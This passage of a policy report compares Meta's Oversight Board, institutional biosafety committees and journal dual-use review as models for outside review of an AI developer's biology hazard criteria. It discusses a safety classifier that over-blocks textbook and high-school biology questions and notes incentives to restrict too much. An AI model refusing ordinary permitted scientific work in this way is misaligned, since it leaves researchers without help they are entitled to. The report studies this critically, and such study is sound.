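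These results are encouraging, but the published summaries mention no comparison group, so some of the increase might have happened without the board. People use both phrases more when there is more news about the Middle East, and Meta relaxed its enforcement generally in January 2025, halfway through the second "shaheed" period.

An idea from one of the board's advisory opinions has probably affected more people than its binding decisions have. Meta now lets users who commit a first, less serious violation complete a short lesson instead of receiving a strike on their account. In three months of early 2025, nearly three million people started the lesson and over 80% finished it, so well over two million avoided a strike. The board's binding decisions that year could have directly restored only a few dozen posts.

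Douek objects more broadly that the board mostly measures changes at Meta and seldom asks whether those changes make anyone better off. A user who receives a more detailed notice may be no more likely to get a wrongly removed post back. She also found that the board was slow to define its goals, which makes its success hard to assess even with good data.

### Politicians and prominent users

In January 2021, Facebook suspended Donald Trump's accounts indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol, then referred its decision to the board. In May, the board agreed that Facebook had been right to restrict the accounts. But, as *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) recounts, it objected that Facebook's rules did not allow indefinite suspensions, and gave the company six months to choose a penalty that the rules allowed. Facebook chose a two-year suspension and restored the accounts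 in early 2023.

Douek considers this an abdication, since Meta created the board to settle such questions, and she sees it as part of a pattern. When Meta asked whether it should keep removing false claims about COVID-19, the board took most of a year, then told Meta to continue for the time being and start reassessing each of the 80 claims on its list. In a case on nudity, the board told Meta to define better criteria but didn't propose any.

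The board's approach to Trump's case had some merit. Courts often send a flawed decision back to the agency that made it, and the board's ruling forced Facebook to replace an indefinite suspension with a fixed term. Still, the board used its binding power to correct the procedure and left the outcome to the company.

Meta followed only some of the board's advisory recommendations in the same case. It accepted one that called for a crisis protocol, and introduced this new procedure for its staff in August 2022. But it refused to conduct a meaningful review of how its own platforms might have contributed to the false story of a stolen election. Such a review could have produced damaging findings about its products.

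During the Trump case, the board also asked Meta about cross-check, a programme that gives prominent users extra reviews before Meta removes their posts. Verfassungsblog's *Articulating Legitimacy through Policy Recommendations* (2022) notes that the programme's problems became widely known only later in 2021, when the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked internal documents. In October 2021, the board publicly reprimanded Meta for giving it misleading answers.

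In December 2022 the board published an opinion on cross-check with 32 recommendations. It found that rule-breaking posts could stay up for days awaiting the extra review, the period when most people see them. Meta admitted to "a lack of governance" and changed how it draws up and audits the list of protected users. It also reported that between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023, the time to a decision fell by 96% for 90% of the tasks in its review queues.

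This is the clearest case of the board influencing how one of Meta's systems works. The figure comes from Meta and leaves out a tenth of the tasks, but even a much smaller improvement would have been worthwhile. However, the board had asked Meta about the programme before the leak and had not received a straight answer. A scientific panel that relied on a developer's replies could miss a hidden restriction in the same way.

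The limits are plainer in the case of Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia. In June 2023 the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which he threatened his political opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his Facebook and Instagram accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts, arguing that a suspension would not fit its existing policies. Cambodia held its election in July, before Meta's 60-day deadline to reply.

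Hun Sen's account mattered much more to his opponents than one video that people had already seen, but the board had binding power only over the video. Meta has since begun letting the board review some decisions about accounts, in a pilot that started in 2026.

### The 2025 overhaul

In January 2025, Meta changed its moderation policies without consulting the board. Among other changes, it ended fact-checking in the United States, stopped scanning proactively for less serious violations, and now allows users to call gay people mentally ill. These may be the most important changes to Meta's moderation since the board began work, and the board had no power to delay them.

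In April the board issued its first decisions under the new rules. Reuters reported that the board let Meta leave up posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms, but ordered the company to remove posts containing racist slurs. It also criticised Meta for acting "hastily" and made 17 recommendations. In its reply, Meta welcomed the decisions that left posts up or restored them and did not mention the others.

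A company can weaken a binding decision in advance by rewriting its rules. Helfer and Land point out that if Meta changes its standards, the board has to apply the new ones to later cases. The board has some protection against this because it also applies human rights law. In 2021 it overturned a decision on the ground that Meta's rule itself violated that law, but it has to make such rulings one post at a time.

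One of the 17 recommendations concerned Community Notes, which replaced fact-checking in the United States and lets users add context to posts they think are misleading. The board asked Meta to compare Community Notes with fact-checking on speed, accuracy and volume, especially when false information threatens public safety, and to report every six months. At the end of 2025, Meta was still "assessing feasibility".

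By then Meta had asked the board for an opinion on introducing Community Notes in other countries. Turner says the board was asked to advise Meta on which factors to consider in the expansion and how to weigh them. The board published its opinion in March 2026. According to CNET's *Meta Gets Called Out by Its Own Oversight Board* (2026), the opinion suggests that the notes are not an effective substitute for the fact-checking Meta had abandoned.

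The opinion came more than a year too late to affect the American programme, though it could still influence what Meta does elsewhere. Meta did not have to ask for the advice and is free to decline it. In 2022 it withdrew a request for advice on the war in Ukraine, against the board's wishes. Meta also benefits from the consultation. In its appendix, it cites the Community Notes request as one reason for closing an older recommendation for research on whether its penalties for spreading misinformation work.

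### Defenders and critics

After the January overhaul, a spokesperson for the Real Facebook Oversight Board, an independent group of critics, told Fast Company (*What does Meta's Oversight Board even do?*, 2025) that the members of Meta's Oversight Board should "resign en masse" because Meta had sidelined them. *Examining the Autonomy of Social Media Content Moderation Oversight Boards* (Okereke, 2025) raises the possibility that Meta set up the board to avoid government regulation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the board's rulings reflect a limited and inconsistent view of free expression.

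In the most thoughtful defence of the board, Helfer and Land compare it with international human rights tribunals, which also depend on the consent of those they judge. They think critics are wrong to compare it with a national court, which has a state to enforce its rulings. Partial and late compliance is normal even at the European Court of Human Rights, the most influential of the human rights tribunals. Such tribunals usually start with narrow powers because governments would not accept broader ones, and many have gained more over decades.

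The board's early history fits this pattern quite well. It refused to drop cases Meta had conceded, turned a minor power to give advice into its main activity, and gained the right to review posts Meta had left up. More recently, it has begun reviewing accounts.

But Helfer and Land acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Many states together create a human rights tribunal, so a single state that dislikes a judgment cannot easily abolish it, whereas Meta alone created the board. They also wrote before the 2025 overhaul and the cuts to the board's funding. Because the board depends on Meta's continued funding, it cannot wait out Meta's resistance as a tribunal can wait out an uncooperative government.

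On the evidence so far, the board has made Meta somewhat fairer and considerably more open. Chu (2026), in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, also credits it with increasing transparency, influencing Meta's policies and expanding public participation. The board has had most success when it asked for clearer rules, better notices or fixes to a system Meta already knew was faulty. When Meta's leadership wanted to change course, the board could only comment afterwards.

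### Where hazard criteria fit

If a developer copied Meta's arrangement, a panel could order Fable 5 to answer a question it had refused, just as Meta's board can order Facebook to restore a post. This would rarely be worth the effort, because a researcher who waits three months for one answer has usually moved on, whereas a restored post can still reach new readers.

A refused application for trusted access is a better subject for a binding decision, because it affects months of work. A panel could usefully follow the board's approach in the Trump case and order the developer to decide again by a fixed date, apply its published conditions and give reasons. The panel would not have to judge for itself whether a lab is safe.

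The toxicologist who objects to the blocking of textbook material needs the hazard criteria changed. At Meta, that would mean changing the written rules, on which the board can only advise. But a classifier's criteria also determine how the product works. After Anthropic revised its biology rules in August, the retrained classifier treated many questions differently. On Facebook, by contrast, a clearer written rule may not change what moderators and software remove.

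A ruling on hazard criteria would have wider effects than most of the Oversight Board's decisions and carry more risk. If the board wrongly restores a post, the damage is normally limited to that post and its copies. But a classifier retrained after a panel wrongly declares a type of toxicology question harmless may also let through questions the panel never considered. A developer therefore has a stronger reason than Meta to keep final authority over its rules.

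That reason does not justify making every ruling on the criteria advisory. A developer could bind itself more narrowly. If the panel found that the criteria wrongly covered a class of questions, the developer would have to change them at the next retraining unless it produced specific evidence of danger, and the panel would decide whether that evidence was good enough. This would protect against serious mistakes without letting the developer refuse a change merely because it was inconvenient.

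The panel could also check compliance more easily than Meta's board, which has to negotiate for internal data to learn whether enforcement has improved. The panel could prepare a few hundred questions, some that the ruling should unblock and some that should stay blocked, and run them through the classifier before and after the change. It should keep the questions secret so that the developer cannot train the classifier to pass. It should also decide for itself when the developer has complied, as Meta's handling of the Content Library shows.

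Some restrictions would be harder for any panel to overturn. Data filtering, for example, takes a developer much longer to reverse than a change to a classifier's rules. The decision to launch Fable 5 with a crude biology filter, instead of delaying it, was one of business strategy, like Meta's overhaul in 2025. No developer is likely to give outsiders a veto over its launch dates. For these decisions, a panel could probably only make advisory recommendations that the developer must answer.

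Sixty days would be too long for such a reply. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only 69 days after Fable 5.1, so a recommendation made at one launch could go unanswered until the next version was almost ready. By then the developer would have settled its training data and most of its safeguards. A deadline of two or three weeks would be demanding, but in June 2026 Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier in less time.

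## Review by biosafety committees

In the United States, a scientist who wants to alter a microbe's genes normally needs approval from an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) before starting. This applies at any institution that receives money for such work from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, usually reviews a decision after the company has carried it out.

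Biosafety committees could vouch for researchers who apply for trusted access to restricted knowledge. A developer could also set up a similar committee, with outside members, to review its own hazard criteria.

### How a committee reviews an experiment

Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) work under the NIH Guidelines, which cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. According to an NIH brochure for researchers, the Guidelines bind everyone who does such research at an NIH-funded institution, even on projects NIH does not pay for. Tulane University's *Recombinant DNA Categories* sorts experiments into six categories, five of which the committee oversees. The riskiest experiments, such as certain ones that give microbes new drug resistance, also need approval from the NIH director. For some low-risk experiments, researchers need only notify the committee.

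In August 2026 NIH proposed a replacement for the Guidelines in its *Request for Comment* (2026). The replacement would extend review to naturally occurring human pathogens and to toxins, but would end review of genetically modified plants. The basic procedure would stay much the same.

The researcher first assesses the risk, chooses the laboratory precautions and submits a protocol. The committee then makes its own assessment. It starts with the organism, which belongs to one of four risk groups depending on how severe the disease is, how easily it spreads and whether treatments exist. Next it considers how genetic changes might alter the organism. Under the draft, if a sequence's origin is hard to recognise in its new setting, reviewers should assume at first that it will work as it did in the original organism. The committee also looks at how staff will handle the material, because needles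 and fine sprays make infection more likely. It then decides which of four biosafety levels the laboratory must meet, and checks the facilities and staff training.

Both the current rules and the draft require at least five members. At least two must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. The institution chooses all the members, including these outsiders. Members may not vote on projects in which they take part or have a financial interest, though they may answer the committee's questions.

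A committee can approve a project, approve it with conditions or withhold approval. If it has doubts, it can often ask for a safer laboratory instead of stopping the work. Under the draft, an approval would last no more than three years, and any change that might affect the risk would need approval too.

A researcher whose protocol is refused can revise it and try again. The draft's sections on the duties of institutions, committees and researchers contain no right of appeal, though institutions could add one, since NIH sets only minimum requirements. Researchers who think the committee has demanded too much containment cannot simply take the dispute to NIH. For the more dangerous pathogens, the draft says that a first request for lower containment should come from the committee's chair or the institution's biosafety officer, so the researcher would need the committee's help to seek less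 containment than it had required.

Still, this researcher is better placed than the toxicologist whose questions a classifier blocks, because the NIH rules are public. The researcher can find the relevant rule and argue about how the committee applied it.

The public can also see some of the committees' work. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, institutions must post the minutes of every meeting held since 1 June 2025, after approving them and removing anything they may withhold. NIH publishes the committees' rosters. Institutions must also supply older minutes on request, according to CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements*. The draft would also require institutions to post incident reports, and encourages them to open meetings to the public when they can.

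### The separate review of dual-use research

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) assesses whether a laboratory can do an experiment safely. Dual-use review, which the US government has required in various forms since 2012, assesses whether someone could misuse the results. A 2024 policy combined the dual-use rules but did not last long.

In May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful in certain ways, and to write a stricter policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaces the 2024 rules and their list of organisms with a broad definition, under which research is dangerous if it has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, and could seriously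 harm society. The government will not fund such research, and work that might fall under the definition needs extra review.

That review starts with the researcher, who must state in writing whether a proposal meets or might meet the definition. If it might, the researcher and the institution's review entity, a panel of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences, prepare a first analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, the researcher and the review entity write a fuller assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous. A single federal body then studies the file and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The agency decides whether to fund the work, and if it does, the review entity checks on the project at least once a year.

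The policy encourages but does not require institutions to include local residents and IBC members in the review entity. It also suggests that members sign confidentiality agreements. Dual-use review is therefore likely to be less open than biosafety review, which is understandable when a detailed explanation could be hazardous.

The agencies that fund the research set up the federal review body, and officials sit on it, though the policy calls it an "independent third-party review body". It must provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that bills introduced in March 2025 would have created an independent board with the power to approve funding. The policy's review body can only make recommendations, and the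 policy gives researchers no way to appeal them.

The penalties also encourage researchers to be cautious. If they fail to recognise and report dangerous research, they can lose their federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The federal body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work raises no concern. Flagging harmless work delays a researcher by some months, but nobody is penalised for it. AI developers have a similar incentive to restrict too much rather than too little.

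Neither system is settled yet. In late November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, showed that NIH was still considering its draft biosafety policy. Comments had closed on 19 October, and NIH (2026) had planned to publish the final version in the autumn. Research that NIH had paused as potentially dangerous also remained paused pending the agency's rules under the July policy. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review entities.

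The July policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. It requires review when someone proposes to make a potentially dangerous computer-designed agent. The White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but the policy gives that group no authority over which questions a developer's model may answer.

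### How well the system works

In Senate testimony, Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at NIH, called American rules on pathogen research arguably the most rigorous in the world. But committees may still apply strict rules poorly, and two committees may treat the same experiment differently.

According to NIH (2026), which compares the existing rules with the draft, institutions can currently record incidents in any format. NIH wants to make standard templates compulsory for incident reports and minutes, to ensure "consistency and information quality". Without them, committees' records are hard to compare. NIH also plans a national centre to collect and analyse data on accidents and near misses, and would not use voluntary reports to punish an institution unless the incident caused an infection or a release into the environment.

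The draft would also let one member or a small group approve several kinds of lower-risk research, which the current rules do not allow. NIH describes this as removing red tape. It developed the draft after hearing from many people who work under the rules, through six regional listening sessions, smaller meetings and written comments. However, attendees at such sessions are not a random sample, and complaints about paperwork do not measure how often committees reach the wrong decision.

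Someone could use biosafety committees' posted minutes to compare the containment levels that 50 universities required for similar experiments. Heavy redactions or vague descriptions might still hide the reasons for any differences.

GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) concluded that the US health department should tell the public more about how it assesses and reduces the risks of research on modified pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The audit covered the department, not local committees, but it suggests that a government reviewer wouldn't automatically explain its decisions better than Anthropic does.

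The research that agencies paused after the 2025 order is the clearest evidence of over-blocking. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that 40 projects were on hold, about half of them involving tuberculosis. Critics thought tuberculosis was a strange target because it spreads slowly and is treatable. The pause also stopped some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

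These decisions show that a public authority with a broad definition and a strong reason to be careful can restrict too much research, though they do not show that local committees make the same mistakes, because federal agencies made them. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, as saying that the July policy could prove either too strict or too lax in practice. It also reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the policy defines the prohibited research too broadly and would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

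### Committees that vouch for researchers

Companies that make DNA to order check their customers, and they often ask for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer when a sequence resembles part of a pathogen or toxin. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes this practice and suggests similar but lighter checks for AI tools trained on biological data. OpenAI considers an institution's "biosafety and security controls" before giving it a less restricted version of its services for life sciences work.

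An IBC could issue a short certificate that names the researcher, the approved project, the biosafety level and the date approval ends. The committee already has this information, so the extra work would be small. The developer would still have to monitor how the researcher used the model, because the committee would not see the researcher's questions.

This would work quite well for a virologist at a well-equipped university once the project had approval. But scientists also want a model's help while planning an experiment, before there is a protocol to approve. A developer could accept an earlier approval for related work, or give temporary access while the committee considers the new protocol.

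IBCs review laboratory research, so they may have nothing to certify for the virologist's colleague who works only on a computer. That would exclude the researcher on genomic language models who had given up on Fable. Plant scientists could also lose their route to a certificate if NIH drops genetically modified plants from its rules. Under the draft, a single committee member could approve work with many toxins, so a toxicologist's certificate might depend on one colleague's judgement. That may be enough for low-risk work, but the developer should know that only one person approved it.

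A start-up without NIH funding may have no IBC, since the NIH rules do not require one. It could follow the rules voluntarily and pay an outside organisation to run a committee. The cost might be reasonable for a company with a laboratory, but the organisation would depend on its clients for income and might be reluctant to refuse them approval. An AI developer could reduce that risk by asking for the protocol and the minutes along with the certificate.

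An independent scientist usually has no institution to appoint a committee. One who rents bench space might use the host laboratory's IBC, but one who works at home on published data could not. Carter and Butchello suggest other evidence, including publications, conference participation, government identification and a video call. They would also accept a reasonable explanation from someone who lacks the usual credentials. Anthropic already admits individual security researchers to its lowest tier of cyber access, so a developer can check people who have no institution.

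A strict certificate rule would exclude even careful laboratories in countries without biosafety committees. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. The developer could instead accept approval from a national regulator, or documents from a funder that had inspected the site. American agencies have a similar problem under the July policy, which requires them to decide whether a laboratory's oversight meets American standards before they fund research in most foreign countries. The developer could use those findings where they exist, but they would not help a laboratory that had never sought American money.

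The certificate may also be more than a developer needs. Carter and Butchello divide biological AI tools into four levels of risk. For the highest level, they would ask for evidence of a specific project only when users receive the whole model. When the developer hosts the model and can monitor its use, they would ask for the user's identity, connection to the scientific community and reason for wanting access. Claude and ChatGPT are hosted this way, though they are general models and not the specialised tools the framework covers. The framework is based on interviews and a workshop with experts, so it does not show which checks would stop an attacker.

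A certificate should therefore be one way to qualify, but not a requirement. If it were required, a university committee could block a researcher's access to AI by declining to sign, and the researcher might have no appeal against either the committee or the developer.

### A committee over the developer's own criteria

Certificates do not change the hazard criteria. If a developer instead gave such a committee authority over the criteria, a rule change would help all four researchers at once. The start-up would not have to hire anyone, and the independent scientist would not need a sponsor.

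Scientists would not all have equal influence on a biosafety committee. The committee would probably recruit its scientists from large universities, so it would hear most about the problems of researchers there. A laboratory abroad might work on a disease that few American researchers study, and the committee might not notice that an AI developer's rule had blocked the laboratory's work. At least one member should come from a country where such diseases are common, and scientists without an institution should be able to submit evidence directly.

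The IBC's most useful feature here is approval in advance. If Anthropic had needed a committee's approval for its biology criteria before launching Fable 5, the committee could have asked why high-school biology was inside the safety margin. It might have accepted the crude classifier for two months but set a deadline for improving it. Urgent new blocks could still take effect at once and be reviewed afterwards.

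The time limit on approvals would be just as useful, though three years is far too long for AI. A developer could let each restriction expire after six months unless the committee renewed it, and would then have to justify carrying the same biology safeguards from one model to the next. One committee member could approve minor corrections and report them to the others, much as NIH proposes for low-risk research.

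The membership rules would need more work. A developer that copied the minimum of five members, two of them outsiders, could fill the other three seats with its own employees and outvote the outsiders. Outsiders should hold a majority, and the developer should not choose them alone, for the same reasons that apply to Meta's trustees. They would also need a different role, because the outside members of an IBC represent people who live near the laboratory, and a model has no equivalent local community. One outsider might represent the public that a biological attack would harm, and another the patients who would benefit from faster research.

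NIH can also impose conditions on a university's grants, or end them, if the university ignores its IBC. A developer's committee would have to rely on the company's own promise to comply, unless a law or a large customer required compliance. The same weakness limits Meta's Oversight Board.

### One laboratory or millions of users

Even a well-designed committee of this kind would face a different problem from the one IBCs know how to handle.

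| | Biosafety committee | Developer setting hazard criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One experiment, described in a protocol | Every question on a topic, most of them not yet asked |
| People | Known staff, whose training the committee can check | Millions of users, mostly strangers |
| Place | A laboratory that staff can inspect | Anywhere |
| Precautions | Containment, equipment and training | Blocks, fallbacks, monitoring and trusted access |
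| After a mistake | The institution can stop the experiment | The user keeps the answer |

A rare danger deserves more weight when more people have access. Suppose one person in a million would use a model to attempt a biological attack. A university with 2,000 biologists would probably never employ such a person, so its institutional biosafety committee could reasonably concentrate on accidents. A model with 100 million users would have about 100 such people among them. Some questions that are safe to discuss with everyone in a university department might therefore be unsafe for a model to answer for all its users, and a biosafety committee's experience would be a poor guide to which questions those are.

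Most of those 100 people would still need materials, equipment and skill. The United States is also tightening a later check, the screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders. By July 2027, federally funded institutions must buy only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. These obstacles are a reason not to treat every refusal as the last barrier before an attack. They are less reassuring about the well-resourced groups that worry Anthropic most, because those groups might make the material themselves.

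The mismatch can also make a committee too strict. A dangerous microbe is no safer to work with because other laboratories have already grown it, so an IBC has no reason to ask whether an experiment is new. For a developer, novelty is often decisive, because an attacker gains very little from information that is in every toxicology textbook. IBCs are also not set up to weigh benefits, since they decide how to do an experiment safely and leave others to judge whether it is worth doing.

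Dual-use reviewers have more relevant experience. Under the July policy, they are to compare risks with benefits, and the possible harms include hazardous information. But they too judge one project at a time, and each project is run by people they can identify. The government's definition also gives them little help in deciding when a fact is already too widely known to be worth restricting.

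## Review of hazardous papers by journals and expert panels

For more than twenty years, journal editors have been deciding which facts are too dangerous to print. Their record is the closest precedent for a panel that reviews AI developers' hazard criteria because editors, unlike biosafety committees, judge information rather than experiments. Like AI developers, editors have to guess what strangers might do with information and cannot take it back once it is released.

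### How journals screen papers

After the anthrax letters of 2001, some scientists and politicians in the United States asked whether journals might be helping terrorists. In January 2003, 32 people, mostly editors and including those of *Nature* and *Science*, agreed on the principles in the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). They accepted that some information is too risky to publish, although they could not "capture it with lists or definitions". They said that an editor who concluded that a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefits should have it changed or refuse to publish it.

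The group also said that papers should contain enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work. This is hard to reconcile with withholding details, because those that scientists need to check a result are often the ones an attacker would need.

*Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes the American Society for Microbiology's procedure, which is one of the more thorough. Software searches every manuscript sent to the society's 16 journals for worrying words, such as the names of pathogens and toxins on a government list. Staff also go through a set of questions about possible misuse. If anything raises a concern, the editor-in-chief reads the paper and may pass it to a committee. Some of the committee's members have served on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government.

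A keyword search is much cruder than Fable 5's safety classifier, but its false positives do less harm. An expert reads the papers it flags, whereas a harmless question that triggers the classifier goes straight to a weaker model.

In an informal survey, an NSABB (2010) working group found that *Science* asked authors and referees to point out dual-use risks, while *Nature* left this to its editors. *Nature* kept its security advisers anonymous but promised to tell authors when security advice had influenced a decision. None of the journals surveyed had a policy for papers that raised security concerns but failed on scientific merit. Researchers could send such a paper to another journal that did no screening.

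Publishers' powers have grown since then. Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, allows the publisher to commission a peer review solely to assess the risk of misuse, and to remove a paper it has already published. But publishers still define dual-use research differently, according to *Governance of dual-use research*, the World Health Organization's report on a meeting it held with them in September 2025. The report also warns about alternative routes to publication, where work that a careful editor has held back can still appear.

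### How many papers they stop

Journals flag very few papers as security risks and reject almost none for that reason. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) collects the available figures. In a sample of 16,000 manuscripts sent to the microbiology society's journals after 2003, three went to extra security review, or about one in 5,300. The Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 as having dual-use potential, or about one in 2,600, and rejected none for that reason.

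Harris (2016), a security researcher advising a committee of the US National Academies, knew of only two papers that editors had rejected because they could not agree with the authors on what to remove, one on smallpox and one on anthrax. Harris does not name the journals. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two other papers, on a new type of botulinum toxin, after the authors agreed to leave out the genetic sequence. Gordon and colleagues report that the microbiology society has never rejected or redacted a paper over dual-use concerns, though it has sometimes published one with an explanatory editorial.

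These numbers could mean that dangerous papers are rare or that editors miss them. Rappert finds the low count remarkable because the United States had put billions of dollars into biodefence research after 2001, much of it in areas likely to raise concerns. Few editors had the experience to recognise a problem. In a 2011 survey that Harris cites, only 11 of 127 editors had dealt with a biosecurity review, though about three-quarters thought they had a responsibility to consider biosecurity threats.

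Written policies were just as scarce. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey by Resnik and colleagues of 400 randomly chosen life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% had a written dual-use policy and 5.8% had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use papers without having heard the term. Policies have since become more common. Roughly half of the leading life-science journals now have one, compared with 22% of leading AI journals.

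Machine-learning conferences, where much AI research first appears, have begun their own ethics reviews. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, sent 13 of about 9,500 submissions to ethics reviewers and rejected four on ethical grounds. Those reviewers also consider issues such as privacy and bias, so the figures are weak evidence of how conferences handle dangerous knowledge.

Editors presume they will publish a paper, and anyone who wants to stop it has to make the case. Anthropic reversed that presumption for biology when it launched Fable 5. It had some reason to, because a model, unlike a printed paper, can answer follow-up questions and correct a user's mistakes in the laboratory. Anthropic also could not have a virologist read every flagged question. But a set of hazard criteria is short enough for experts to read in full, and they could ask the developer to justify each restriction,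 as an editor would.

### The bird flu papers

The best-known dispute over publication began in the autumn of 2011 with two papers on H5N1 bird flu. People rarely caught this virus, but it had killed about 59% of those known to be infected. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam had submitted one paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. Both groups had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people.

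Scientists had not known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, so the finding was an important warning. NSABB reviewed the papers and recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board's chair, Paul Keim, said everybody had agreed on this, according to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011). Keim expected the details to get out eventually but hoped to gain time for work on vaccines and a wider debate.

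The researchers received the board's advice on 1 December, and the government announced it on 20 December as a non-binding recommendation. The editor of *Science* said the journal's response would depend heavily on a written government plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. The editor of *Nature* also wanted flu researchers to have full access. Fouchier's team disagreed with the board but had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, and sent *Science* a new version about a week before the announcement. A spokesman for Kawaoka's university argued that people tracking the virus in the wild needed to know which mutations to look for.

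The compromise failed over the next three months. About 40 flu researchers announced a pause in this kind of work, which lasted roughly a year. In February the authors presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting, where participants favoured eventual publication in full. Meanwhile, US officials concluded that they could not quickly build a secure channel for sharing the details, if they could build one at all. Both authors revised their papers to clarify their findings.

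The government then called NSABB to a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March 2012. It asked the board to assess how someone might misuse the revised papers, weigh the risks and benefits of communicating the results, and recommend whether and how fully the journals should publish the papers. Members questioned the authors, heard from flu experts, editors and public health officials, and received a classified security briefing.

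The board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the papers would not help an attacker in the near term. They also thought the results could improve surveillance, and that withholding them might damage international cooperation on flu.

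The minority reached the opposite conclusion about the danger of Fouchier's revised paper. The altered viruses seemed to them as harmful as the original strain, and they thought the paper would be directly useful to an attacker. They also doubted that health authorities could make much use of the data soon, because existing surveillance was too weak to catch such a virus before it spread.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the revised paper to *Science*. Unlike NSABB's advice, this requirement was legally binding.

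### Complaints about the March meeting

Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, accused NIH officials of arranging the meeting to produce a reversal. In a leaked letter, described in CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he called the agenda "one-sided". The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them. Osterholm had also wanted to hear from people who monitored bird flu in the field, and he found the security briefing nearly useless.

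Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible, rejected these charges point by point (CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012)). Patterson replied that the board had judged revised papers with new data and had not been reconsidering the originals. NIH had sent members a draft agenda eight days before the meeting and found no comments from Osterholm. Two officials with knowledge of surveillance had attended, and several members had found the briefing helpful. (Osterholm's research centre publishes CIDRAP News, although it reported both letters at length.)

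Patterson's answer about the revised papers is strong, but the answer about disinterested experts is weaker. Patterson pointed out that the board's members were experts chosen for their impartiality, but they still had to rely on witnesses for technical facts, and NIH had organised the programme. Harris adds that NIH funded and staffed the board while also sponsoring much of the research it might review.

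The authors and their supporters had their own complaint about the December advice. They thought it would keep useful knowledge from people fighting the disease but not from anyone determined to find it. Kawaoka also argued publicly that the altered virus had not killed any ferrets. The board needed this information, and a sceptical reading of it, before it decided rather than three months later.

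A scientific panel for AI could avoid some of this trouble by choosing its own witnesses. It could let the developer and the scientists bringing a challenge each suggest experts, then add at least one who had nothing to gain from the result. Members who disagreed with the choice could record their objection before the hearing.

### Did the experts contradict themselves?

The board first agreed that the details should be withheld, but about four months later a two-thirds majority favored publishing Fouchier's paper. Some of that change was reasonable, since the authors had clarified how dangerous their viruses were and a panel should be willing to change its mind when the evidence changes.

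The split in March is more troubling, because 18 people with the same manuscript disagreed about whether the altered virus was still highly lethal. The question was biological, though their judgments may also have reflected how much risk they would accept. Experts on an AI panel would probably disagree in the same way about whether a model's answer gives an attacker real help.

The options had also changed between the two meetings. In December the board could recommend publishing the conclusions and sharing the details privately, but by March nobody had found a way to share them. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that American policy made a compromise difficult. Under a 1985 directive, the results of basic research are either open or classified. Some members who had supported redaction may still have thought it the best choice, but preferred full publication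 to suppressing the paper.

Trusted access programmes already let AI developers share restricted information with approved users without releasing it to everyone, an option the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) lacked. A divided panel could therefore recommend keeping the general block but making trusted access easier to get for people who need the information, though this would help only scientists who can meet the programme's conditions.

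NSABB's published reasons show how many members dissented, which factual claim divided them and what kind of new information would reopen the question. A panel reviewing hazard criteria would do well to publish this much too, so that a scientist with better evidence would know which point to challenge.

### Advice that nobody had to follow

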